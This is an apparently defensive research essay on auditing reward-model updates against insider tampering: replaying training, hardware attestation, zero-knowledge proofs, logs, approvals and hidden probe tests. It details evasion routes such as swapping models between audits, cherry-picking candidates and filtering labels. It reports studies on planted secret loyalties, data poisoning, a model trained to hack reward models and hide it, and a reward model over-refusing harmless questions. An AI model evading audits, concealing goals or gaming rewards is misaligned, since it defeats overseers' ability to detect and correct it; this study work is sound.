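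Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a less demanding test based on short-term memorisation. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. An auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data listed just before it. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The team trained a language model with 124 million parameters and examined public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion.

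The memorisation test could detect that a developer had skipped even 5% of the declared data in a segment, but not that it had added undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. When the researchers secretly added programming code amounting to 5% of a segment, the memorisation test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker could probably add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected. Their method also can't yet detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

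The researchers say the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist in advance. This rules it out for the policy but not necessarily for the reward model. When refreshes are weeks apart, the developer can finish each set of comparisons before training on it. They also describe a variant for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch. They did not test it on reward models, and the memorisation effect might be weaker or stronger for comparisons than for ordinary text.

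An auditor could check the policy by replaying its updates with the logged answers and rewards, without regenerating the answers. A match would show that these rewards could have moved the policy from one checkpoint to the next. If the training code had received different rewards, a match would be unlikely unless someone had faked the record to produce one. The auditor would need the exact order in which the batches arrived. In asynchronous training, that order depends on which machines finish first, so the random seeds aren't enough to recover it.

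Some later work tries to eliminate the rounding differences. According to Cankaya, the Verde system gets identical results on several types of Nvidia processor by fixing the order of operations and using more precise numbers. An auditor could then compare fingerprints without a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues think statistical checks will remain necessary where hardware and software vary, which is likely in a large training run.

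For long segments, Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to repeat the segment and save checkpoints more often. The auditor could then choose a short stretch to check independently. This would suit Hong's system, where one pass through the data includes about 20 updates to the reward model.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

With hardware attestation, an auditor doesn't have to repeat a calculation, because the processor signs a statement about the original one. Duddu and colleagues tested a form that suits reward models well, in which the processor signs the fingerprints of an input, a model and an output together. For a reward server, these would be the answer, the reward model and the score.

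The processor took about 23 to 32 milliseconds to produce each statement. At 30 milliseconds per reward, attesting to all 3,072,000 rewards in the imaginary run would take nearly 26 hours of processing. Producing one statement for all 512 rewards in each step would take about three minutes in total, plus the time to compute the fingerprints. Duddu and colleagues also suggest attesting once to a signing key and then signing each result with it. In their tests on very small models, this still made a single prediction take 17% to 117% longer.

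Attesting to training added much less time in relative terms, at most 0.32%. This figure compares training with and without attestation inside a protected part of an Intel processor, so it doesn't include the time added by moving the training there. Even their largest model, which was still very small, took almost 11 hours to train. They expect newer processors, such as Nvidia's H100, to handle much larger models.

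Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between computational integrity (a given program produced an output from a given input) and data integrity (the program got its data from the right source). An attestation could show that the declared code trained a reward model on a particular file of comparisons, but the auditor would need something else, such as a signature from the labelling company, to show where the file came from. The training code also has to check the signature on each score and reject unsigned ones, or someone could attest to one set of scores and train on another.

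The method requires trusting the manufacturer. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have extracted secret keys from protected processors, and someone with such a key could sign false statements. Cankaya does not rely on this hardware because rival governments could interfere with its manufacture. Such interference seems less worrying when the suspect is an insider at an AI company, who is unlikely to control Intel or Nvidia. But an insider may have physical access to the machines, so the developer would still need to guard them and record who enters.

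### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs, such as the weights of a reward model. The auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer or repeat the calculation. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 6,000 steps would take 61 days. A 70-billion-parameter reward model is about 7,000 times as large as that image model.

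Liang and colleagues make proofs practical for larger models by leaving training out of them. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on it. Committing first prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The proof reveals little about how the developer trained the model, but it is close to what an auditor needs for re-scoring. A developer could prove that a committed reward model gives an answer a certain score without handing over the model file. The system allows different final calculations, so it should be able to handle a reward score, though the team did not try one.

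Proving 300 scores from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours on one processor, at 131 seconds for 512 tokens. Proving all the rewards in the imaginary run would take almost 13 years. The developer would also need a new commitment for each version. At the measured rate, each commitment for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half hours, which is manageable for weekly refreshes but far too slow for updates at every step. These figures may be optimistic, because Liang and colleagues added up the times for separate operations on synthetic data and did not prove a complete pass through a real model. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded for whole-number arithmetic, so its score may differ slightly from the one used in training, and the auditor would again need a tolerance.

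Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim to prove the training itself. They reduce the work by leaving the original model unchanged and training only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Their system can also prove that each data source stayed within a declared quota, which would help an auditor check the mix of labellers. But the results come from the team's own preprint, which contains long passages on subjects far from fine-tuning, such as Wi-Fi sensing. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training update for a full language model with current techniques. Adapters may be easier, but the claim needs independent confirmation before an auditor relies on it.

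| Method | What a successful check shows | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a model's output (Karvonen and colleagues) | The declared model could have produced the logged output | 30 billion parameters | One pass through the model per sample |
| Repeating training segments (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data leads from one checkpoint to the next | 124 million trained, 1 billion examined | The original cost of each repeated segment, and 1.3% of training for the cheaper tests |
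| Hardware attestation (Duddu and colleagues) | Known code ran on known inputs, if the hardware is sound | 14.7 million | At most 0.32% for training, 23–32 milliseconds per statement |
| Proof of a model's output (Liang and colleagues) | A committed model gives the claimed result | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Proof of full training (Kaizen) | The declared method produced the weights | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
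| Proof of adapter training (Akgül and colleagues) | The declared method and data produced the adapter | Adapters of rank 8 and 16 | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |

When a developer refreshes its reward model every few weeks, the most practical combination of checks today seems to be for the auditor to re-score a sample of answers and repeat some of the reward-model training. Both checks use ordinary hardware, but the developer has to give the auditor access to the files, either directly or in a secure room.

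### What the developer would have to keep

Most of these checks fail if the developer has deleted the reward model. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB. If the developer refreshed it every five hours for 30 days and kept every version, the 144 copies would take up about 20 TB, which a large developer could easily store. Saving a copy at each of 10,000 training steps would take 1.4 PB, about 70 times as much.

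A copy of the weights is enough for re-scoring, but not for restarting training. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter and usually a more precise copy of the weights. Together, these add about 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint that can restart training would take about 980 GB, and 144 of them would take about 141 TB. The developer would also have to save the policy if the auditor wanted to replay its updates.

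If the developer updates the reward model at every step, they could save one checkpoint in every 100. Over 10,000 steps, these checkpoints would take up about 98 TB, including everything needed to restart from them. To examine a version between two checkpoints, the auditor would repeat up to 99 steps. Rounding differences could build up over those steps, so the recovered reward model might give slightly different scores from the original.

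The answers and rewards take much less space. About three million answers of 500 tokens each would take up roughly 6 GB of text, so there is little reason to keep only a sample.

A declaration should state how long the developer will keep these records and what happens if any are missing. In Cankaya's scheme, a developer that can't produce data matching an earlier hash fails the check. If the data exists but repeating the calculation gives a different result, the mismatch leads to an investigation, because it could come from a false statement or a technical fault. The same distinction would work for reward models. If missing data didn't count as a failure, an insider could delete a version that would not pass and blame a storage problem.

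## What could an insider still do between refreshes?

Even if a developer sets an update rule in advance, keeps a record of changes and lets an auditor re-score samples, an insider might still exploit facts that nobody is required to record. How much that matters depends on who the insider is and what they can access.

### Which insiders, and how likely are they?

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) set out who might secretly alter an AI system and how. They worry most about changes that make a model serve the attacker. The worst case is a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a model advancing a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. That paper lists AI company executives and hostile states among the possible beneficiaries.

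Reward models are part of post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on a huge body of text. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to alter it. Someone with that access can also study the developer's filters and learn what they miss. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than text from the web, because companies expect outsiders to plant material online and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. They give no figures on what companies do. They also note that where a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, outsiders could reward bad answers without inside access.

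An engineer can handle the data, code and weights directly, and a junior researcher's daily work attracts little attention. A chief executive may never work on a training script, but can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. An update rule therefore restrains an engineer more than an executive, who may be able to amend the rule or replace the people who apply it.

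Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" to attempt an attack and nation-states as the most likely. The two groups overlap, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. The threat of prosecution should deter some insiders. But as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested in court whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who use legitimate access to sabotage a model.

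There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would target a reward model. In an earlier essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee called tampering through human feedback "improbable", because the attacker would have to do a prohibitive amount of labelling or corrupt anonymous workers, and would probably leave a paper trail. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, Forethought expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, though simple backdoors were already feasible.

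The argument about labour is weaker when an insider doesn't need to write any labels. In the imaginary run with three reward models, at most 50,000 comparisons determined more than three million rewards, and an insider could influence those rewards by choosing which honest labels to keep. The paper trail is a better objection, but only if someone keeps the records.

There appears to be no published case of an insider tampering with a reward model, but unauthorised changes to other parts of AI systems do happen. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising theories of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. The company admitted that someone had got round its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It had already blamed an employee for an unapproved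 change that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter reviews and said it would publish its prompts. In July the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, still asked which checks the company had put in place.

A system prompt is far easier to change than a reward model, and anyone using Grok could see the result. A changed reward model would affect behavior gradually, through training, and users would have no altered text to find.

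### Facts missing from the record

If engineers stopped the imaginary run for ten minutes to load version 2, the record doesn't cover those minutes, because no steps passed. Someone could have replaced the policy during the pause, and the step numbers would still have no gaps. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about replacements of this kind, and point out that fingerprints are hard to use during training because the weights keep changing.

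Nothing should change while training is paused, so the developer can record the fingerprints of the policy, the training algorithm's saved state and the queue of waiting answers when the run stops, and again just before it resumes. If the auditor receives the first set at the start of the pause, nobody can adjust it later to match the second. Stopping for ten minutes once a week would take about 0.1% of the training time. A system like Hong's, which updates its reward model at every step, has no natural pauses, so the auditor would have to replay the training between checkpoints instead.

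An insider could also exploit the choice between candidates when several pass. A list of rejected candidates shows how many attempts a team needed, but not why it chose one passing candidate over another. Suppose the passing candidates differ by chance in how generously they score answers that praise the developer. If those differences follow a bell curve, the most generous of three candidates will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the most generous of ten will be 1.54 above it. An insider could pick the most generous candidate at every refresh, and every test result in the record would still be accurate.

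The simplest way to remove the choice between candidates is to require that the first one to pass goes into service. A team could still train extra candidates privately and submit only its favourite. Deriving the random seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues suggest, would help because the declared data and code would then produce only one candidate, apart from rounding differences. If that candidate failed, including the attempt number in the calculation would give the next one its own seed. The developer would have to commit to the data beforehand, since dropping one comparison would change the seed and produce a different candidate.

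An entry can name the right labelling company and the right version of the instructions even though the data has changed. For example, the company might deliver 10,000 comparisons, 300 of them about the developer's own conduct. Labellers preferred the critical answer in 200 of these and the favourable one in 100. If a filter removes 150 of the 200, the majority on that subject reverses, but the batch shrinks by only 1.5%. The entry would need to show what the company delivered, what the labellers read and what the filter removed.

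To supply those facts, the labelling company could sign each raw batch together with the instructions its workers saw, and send the fingerprint to the auditor before the developer receives the batch. The developer would then log every later change to the data, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, and the auditor could compare the raw and final batches subject by subject. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known-bad examples that a working filter should catch, which would reveal whether someone had weakened the filter without renaming it. The preference comparisons themselves are worth keeping and sampling, because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that monitoring the training data exposed planted examples, while tests of the finished model's behaviour mostly failed.

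Emergencies are harder to judge afterwards because people may have had good reasons to skip the usual checks. An entry might name the emergency version without giving the measurement that justified it. The rule should require that measurement and the saved policy it came from, so that the auditor can repeat the test. It should also specify which earlier version returns to service, normally the most recent one that still passes. Otherwise, whoever declares the emergency can choose any version that has ever passed.

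A day's notice to the auditor is reasonable when each version lasts for weeks, but with a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a run could go through almost five versions in a day. For a fast system, the rule should set the deadline in training steps or require the run to stay paused until the auditor has received the notice. A run with three declared emergencies probably needs a new declaration, even if no one is acting dishonestly.

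If the auditor inspects only the reward model in service on the day of a visit, an insider could use an altered version between visits and restore the sound one before the auditor arrives. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about unaccountable executives, worked similarly, with software that detected official tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. That guess is about finished products, but a reward model inside a training cluster has no outside users who might notice a difference.

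Surprise checks help only if the substitution is long or frequent. If an undeclared version runs for two hours a day, one check at a random time has a 1 in 12 chance of finding it, and daily checks for 30 days have a 93% chance of finding it at least once. If the substitution happens on only one of those days, the chance falls to 8%, and if the insider knows when the checks will take place, it is zero. A score log that the developer commits to as the run proceeds would show which version was running between checks, because the auditor could re-score answers from any past moment.

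### Small permitted changes that add up

An update rule might limit how far each reward model can differ from the previous one. Suppose the probe set contains 1,000 pairs of answers, and two versions "disagree" on a pair when they prefer different answers. If the rule allows 2% disagreement, each refresh can reverse the preference on up to 20 pairs.

Every refresh could obey this rule while the sequence travelled a long way. If D is the share of pairs on which two versions disagree, and R₁ is the first version, then after n refreshes

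$$D(R_1,R_{n+1}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(R_i,R_{i+1}) \le 0.02\,n$$

Twenty refreshes can therefore produce up to 40% disagreement with the first version. Reaching that maximum requires 20 different pairs to change each time. If each refresh instead reversed a random 2% of pairs, some would change back, and the expected disagreement would be

$$\frac{1-(1-2\times0.02)^n}{2}$$

| Refreshes | Most disagreement with version 1 that the rule permits | Expected disagreement if reversals are random |
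|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 40% | 28% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% |

An auditor who found 40% disagreement after 20 refreshes would know that no pair had changed back. This would show that the reward models had moved steadily in one direction, but not why. The labellers' standards might have changed, or the developer might have been correcting a real mistake.

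Each version therefore also needs a comparison with a fixed reference, such as version 1. If the rule limits disagreement with that reference to 10%, the sequence could reach the limit after five refreshes at the earliest. The developer could then have to file a new declaration, explain which pairs changed and have people check them. Reaching the limit shouldn't automatically end the run, because developers refresh reward models to change them. The developer should keep reporting disagreement with version 1 even after the auditor accepts a newer reference, because otherwise the reported total could start again from zero.

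An overall limit can also allow a large change on one subject. If 20 of the 1,000 pairs concern elections, a single refresh could reverse all of them and stay within the 2% allowance. The rule needs separate limits for sensitive subjects and enough probe pairs on each to apply them. With fewer than 50 pairs on a subject, a 2% limit would forbid even one reversal.

Some changes compound over successive refreshes. If each refresh is allowed to widen the gaps between scores by 5%, the gaps can be about 2.65 times as wide after 20 refreshes (1.05²⁰). Unless normalisation removes the difference, this has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient λ by 2.65. A limit on the total change in scale since the start of the run would prevent this.

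### Why a temporary change can last

Restoring the right reward model doesn't undo the changes that training has already made to the policy's weights, and the next version of the reward model starts from that altered policy.

If the KL penalty still measures distance from the original policy, a long enough run under the right reward model could in theory undo the damage, but real runs often stop before that point.

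The policy's answers also become the next comparison data, which can make a habit hard for labellers to correct. Suppose a temporary reward model teaches the policy to praise a certain company, and a share p of its answers to relevant questions now contain the praise. If the developer draws two answers at random, the chance that one contains the praise and the other doesn't is

$$2p(1-p)$$

When p is 60%, 48% of pairs have one response with the praise and one without. When p is 99%, only 2% do, so about 200 of 10,000 new comparisons would let labellers express a preference about the praise. Comparisons collected before the change would still contain this contrast, which is a reason to keep them in the training data.

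A lack of variety in the policy's answers also slows its recovery. If the training code compares 16 answers to each question, as Hong's does, and 99% of answers contain the praise, then in about 85% of groups every answer contains it, so even a perfect reward model can't favour one without it.

In restart experiments by Wolf and colleagues, over-optimised policies often failed to recover, which the team attributed partly to the policies' answers becoming less varied. This evidence is indirect because the experiments studied over-optimisation in small simulated systems, not sabotage. A deliberate change might be easier to remove, particularly if it affected only a few subjects, or harder if someone had chosen it to last.

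OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident in commercial models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers higher if they contained these words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

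The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that personality. OpenAI also found many examples of the habit in the data it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. This is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread through reused answers. It doesn't show how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came that way, because the model's training began before OpenAI found the cause, and the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly.

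Forethought recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training, and would add it only after someone has tracked and vetted its origin. For reward models, this means recording which policy version wrote each answer in the comparison data. If an auditor found that reward model version 2 in the imaginary run was compromised, the developer would return to the policy saved at step 2,100 and discard the comparisons of answers that later policies wrote. Version 3 trained on 50,000 comparisons, and the last 10,000 compared answers from policies trained under version 2. Without a record of which policy wrote each answer, the developer would have to guess which 10,000 to discard.

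### Collusion

Two-person approval stops an engineer from deploying a reward model alone. It also lets an honest colleague see each change, if they examine the evidence. A second signature on a one-line summary adds little, so each approver should sign the fingerprints of the file, the data and the test results. Banerjee and Aarne recommend approval by several people for changes to datasets and filters as well as for deployment, which would extend the protection to the steps before a candidate model exists.

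Two people who collude can approve each other's changes if they are allowed to choose when they serve. Drawing the approvers at random makes this harder. If two of ten eligible people are colluding, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 45, or about 2%. But the chance that this happens at least once grows with the number of refreshes, reaching 36% over 20 refreshes, and once may be enough if the policy keeps what it learned.

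The arithmetic also assumes that the other eight people are free to refuse. If all ten report to the same executive, that executive may be able to pressure them to agree or decide who is eligible. At least one approver should therefore work outside the executive's chain of command, perhaps for the auditor, and any use of override authority should be reported directly to the auditor as a separate entry. The developer could also divide knowledge of its filters among several teams so that no insider understands them all. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this can make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who still know the whole system.

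If an outside party holds the logs, even a chief executive can't rewrite old entries unnoticed. But the people who write the entries can agree to record a false one, which the custodian will then preserve unchanged. An honest auditor could still expose it by re-scoring answers or checking the labelling company's signed batches, because the colluders don't control that evidence.

If the custodian takes part, it could accept fingerprints late or replace old ones. A second custodian with a different employer would make this harder, as long as the two regularly compare their copies. If the conspiracy includes the developer's approvers, both custodians and the labelling company, the record could look normal. Investigators would then have to rely on tests of the models or on someone who reveals what happened.

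Requiring more people makes it more likely that someone will report the scheme. If each participant independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 27% with three participants and 57% with eight. These figures are illustrative, and loyalty or fear could keep everyone silent. The protection would also weaken if AI agents took over the work of several approvers and one executive controlled the agents' instructions.

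## Can an accurate record still conceal a bad reward model?

Auditors need to test the reward models themselves, even when everyone who signs the record is honest, because a complete record shows where a reward model came from but not whether it gives high scores to answers that deserve them.

Suppose someone alters 150 labels in a batch of 10,000 comparisons before anyone computes its fingerprint. The fingerprint is still valid, because it identifies the altered batch exactly. An auditor could retrain the reward model on that batch, get matching weights, re-score thousands of answers and find no discrepancy.

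Even when the labels are honest, an accurate record of a reward model's origins may not show whether the model is sound. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same comparisons and settings. They then scored every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Shrinking it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even after that many, reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both.

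One-word answers are a narrow test, but ten public reward models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same split. In the hypothetical run from the earlier sections, all three reward models started from the same base weights, and each trained on at most 50,000 comparisons. They would probably share the base model's leanings, so comparing them would not reveal those leanings.

Auditors also need a standard for judging whether a reward model is sound. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over others, and that different models tended to favour the same groups (an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect). Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that either is fair. The declaration should specify how the reward model should score contested cases, for example that criticism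 of the developer must meet the same standard as criticism of its rivals. Without this, an auditor who finds a preference has no basis for calling it a breach.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The simplest test at each refresh is the accuracy check already suggested for the update rule. It will catch a reward model that is broadly broken, but a model with a good score can still make many errors. On one developer's held-out comparisons, the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) agreed with people between 71.0% and 81.2% of the time. An auditor can't treat every disagreement as suspicious when respectable reward models disagree with people this often.

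An auditor should measure a reward model's accuracy separately on stored answers and on answers from the current policy, since the two may differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) did this with answers from an existing dataset and answers from the policy that was about to train.

Accuracy is a rough guide to how well the trained policy will perform. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models with different benchmark scores to train policies. The benchmark helped identify the weakest reward models, but policies performed about equally well with any reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or had trained on different kinds of questions. A minimum accuracy is worth declaring, but an auditor shouldn't treat a small rise above it as strong evidence of a better reward model.

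Accuracy is least useful for finding a narrow fault. On a random test of 1,000 comparisons, a reward model that is right 70% of the time will typically get 700 right, give or take about 14. If 2% of the comparisons concern one company and the new version ranks all of them the opposite way, its score drops by only about eight, which is less than the usual variation from chance.

### Changes in ranking on a hidden probe set

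A more sensitive test compares how the old and new versions rank the same answers. Raw scores are unsuitable because a refresh can shift or rescale them without changing any preference. Their average can also hide a real change. If the old version scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and the new one scores them 0, 1 and 2, the average stays the same but the ranking is reversed.

Rankings discard the size of each preference. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, the reward model predicts an almost even split between them, so a reversal between versions means little. The auditor could count only reversals in which both versions predicted a clear majority, say at least 60%, and record the spread of scores separately.

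The table shows how a reversal can hide in an average. The numbers are invented, and people have labelled all 1,000 pairs.

| Subject of the pairs | Pairs | Old version correct | New version correct | Correct before, wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 20 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Everything else | 980 | 686 | 694 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 44 |

Both versions score 70%, but the new version has reversed its preference on every pair about the company, and a small improvement on other pairs makes up for the loss.

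A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 4.4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 6.3%. A declaration that limits the negative flip rate should specify which calculation it uses.

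A limit on the overall flip rate would not be enough, because honest retraining also causes flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining a classifier from its original pretrained weights on old and new data together improved its performance but produced a high rate of negative flips. The imaginary developer trains its reward models this way. In the table, the two versions disagree on 88 pairs, and 68 of those have nothing to do with the company. A cap tight enough to catch the other 20 might block most ordinary refreshes, and so might the 2% limit used earlier to illustrate cumulative change. The separate limits for sensitive subjects suggested earlier would solve this problem too, provided that the auditor has chosen the right subjects.

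Choosing test questions is difficult. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that favoured refusals even for harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, not used in the training, penalised the same refusals. The two models did not conflict on another dataset, where the questions were harmful and refusing was correct. An auditor who tested only harmful questions would have missed the fault. Running a second, separately trained reward model takes little extra work and can reveal disagreements worth investigating, although it will miss any bias that the two models share.

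Software can also suggest biases that nobody thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and identified six candidate biases. Some were preferences for features that could make an answer look more complete or professional without improving its substance. Fifty pairs were enough because these biases affect many answers. A preference that affects one pair in 500 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 50.

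The probe set has to stay hidden, because an insider who knew the pairs could make sure that a candidate reward model ranked them correctly. An auditor who sends the pairs to the developer's server reveals them on first use. The auditor could instead run the reward model on a machine that the developer can't monitor, after the developer has committed to the model file. Where that isn't possible, the auditor could write new pairs for each refresh. If the developer has kept its old reward models, the auditor can score the new pairs with those too and still compare versions.

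### Answers that differ only in whom they favour

An auditor can test for favouritism by changing the person or group involved and keeping everything else the same. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in race or gender, where the difference should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score each answer under both versions of the question. They kept only answers that needed no rewording to fit both versions. The same answer tended to score higher when the question mentioned a white or male person.

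The effect was larger for answers that the policy had originally written for the white or male version, so it can't all be explained by the reward model adding a constant to every answer for one group. Rescaling within each question would cancel such a constant.

Demir and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 1,000 steps against the unchanged reward model. Ordinary training improved the general quality of the answers but also made the policy more biased. The four alternatives they tried slowed the growth of bias without preventing it, and each ended with a smaller gap than ordinary training on a test of discriminatory decisions. Nobody had tampered with anything, so an accurate change record for this run would have shown nothing wrong.

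To check for favouritism towards a company, an auditor could compare gaps between scores, since raw scores for different questions aren't comparable. Let A and B be two companies, with one favourable and one critical answer about each. The measure of favouritism is

$$F = [R(A,\text{favourable})-R(A,\text{critical})]-[R(B,\text{favourable})-R(B,\text{critical})]$$

If the favourable and unfavourable answers score 5.1 and 4.3 for A, and 1.9 and 2.4 for B, then F is 0.8 − (−0.5), or 1.3. The reward model therefore predicts that the odds of people preferring the favourable answer are about 3.7 times as high for A as for B.

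The test is fair only if the facts are equally true of both companies. If A has recalled a faulty product and B hasn't, the reward model should score criticism of them differently. Demir's team worked with domain experts on a policy for labelling each pair of questions by whether the difference between them should matter. An auditor could avoid many disputes over which differences matter by inventing an incident and attributing it to each company in turn. Using several rivals would help show whether one company gets special treatment or scores vary from name to name.

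### Reading the new comparisons

An auditor can also read the comparisons added since the last refresh. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condenses comparison data into written principles that people can inspect for unintended biases. These principles could reveal a general change, such as a growing preference for long answers. But if only 150 of 10,000 comparisons concern the company, a short list of principles might not reflect them. The auditor should therefore summarise comparisons on sensitive subjects separately.

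Corrupted comparisons can be harder to recognise than corrupted example answers, because both answers may be ordinary and only the label wrong. A filter for offensive or dangerous text would pass them, since finding the error requires judging which answer people should have preferred. Published attacks have left a reward model's ordinary accuracy intact, and Banerjee and Aarne note that some corrupted data have passed filters.

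### What auditors found when someone planted a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct evidence on how inspecting training data compares with questioning a finished model. They trained versions of the language model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme actions, including violence, when a user already held extreme views and the action would benefit a particular politician. The model was supposed to behave normally in other conversations. The training data consisted of synthetic conversations for the model to imitate, not comparisons for a reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward model refreshes.

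For three of the models, each with 7 billion parameters, they mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones and varied the poison fraction, the share of the training data that was planted. All three models learned the behaviour.

| Poison fraction | Planted behaviour appeared when it should | Detected by a fixed set of black-box tests | Planted, among conversations the monitor rated most concerning |
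|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% without the politician's name, at most 3.3% with it | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0% without the politician's name, at most 3.3% with it | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% without the politician's name, at most 3.3% with it | 1 of 3 |

Black-box tests use a model's answers without looking inside it. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty and writing the beginning of its reply. They collected 30 responses per technique at each level of prior knowledge, so a single success is 3.3%. They also had an automated auditor hold 300 full conversations across the three models. The behaviour appeared three times, always when the auditor already knew both the politician and the circumstances that triggered it.

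Lamerton and Roger used another language model as a monitor, asking it to rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was. They point out that one planted conversation among three alarms is enough to start an investigation. But the samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to no more than half of them. The planted conversations also blatantly encouraged extreme acts, and a comparison that prefers a slightly kinder answer about a company would look much less alarming.

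The experiment doesn't show how little planted data would be enough. All three models were trained on roughly the same number of planted examples, about 48,000 including repeats, and the lower fractions came from adding more ordinary conversations. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to produce a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase, it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. An inspector may therefore have much less planted data to find when the behaviour is simpler.

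### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted an objective about reward models in a language model. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. The model also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of scoring highly with reward models.

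Four teams investigated without knowing any of this, and Anthropic gave them different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three teams identified the cause and the list of mistakes, each after finding the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found that part of the data in 90 minutes with sparse autoencoders. These translate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, so they require access to its internals.

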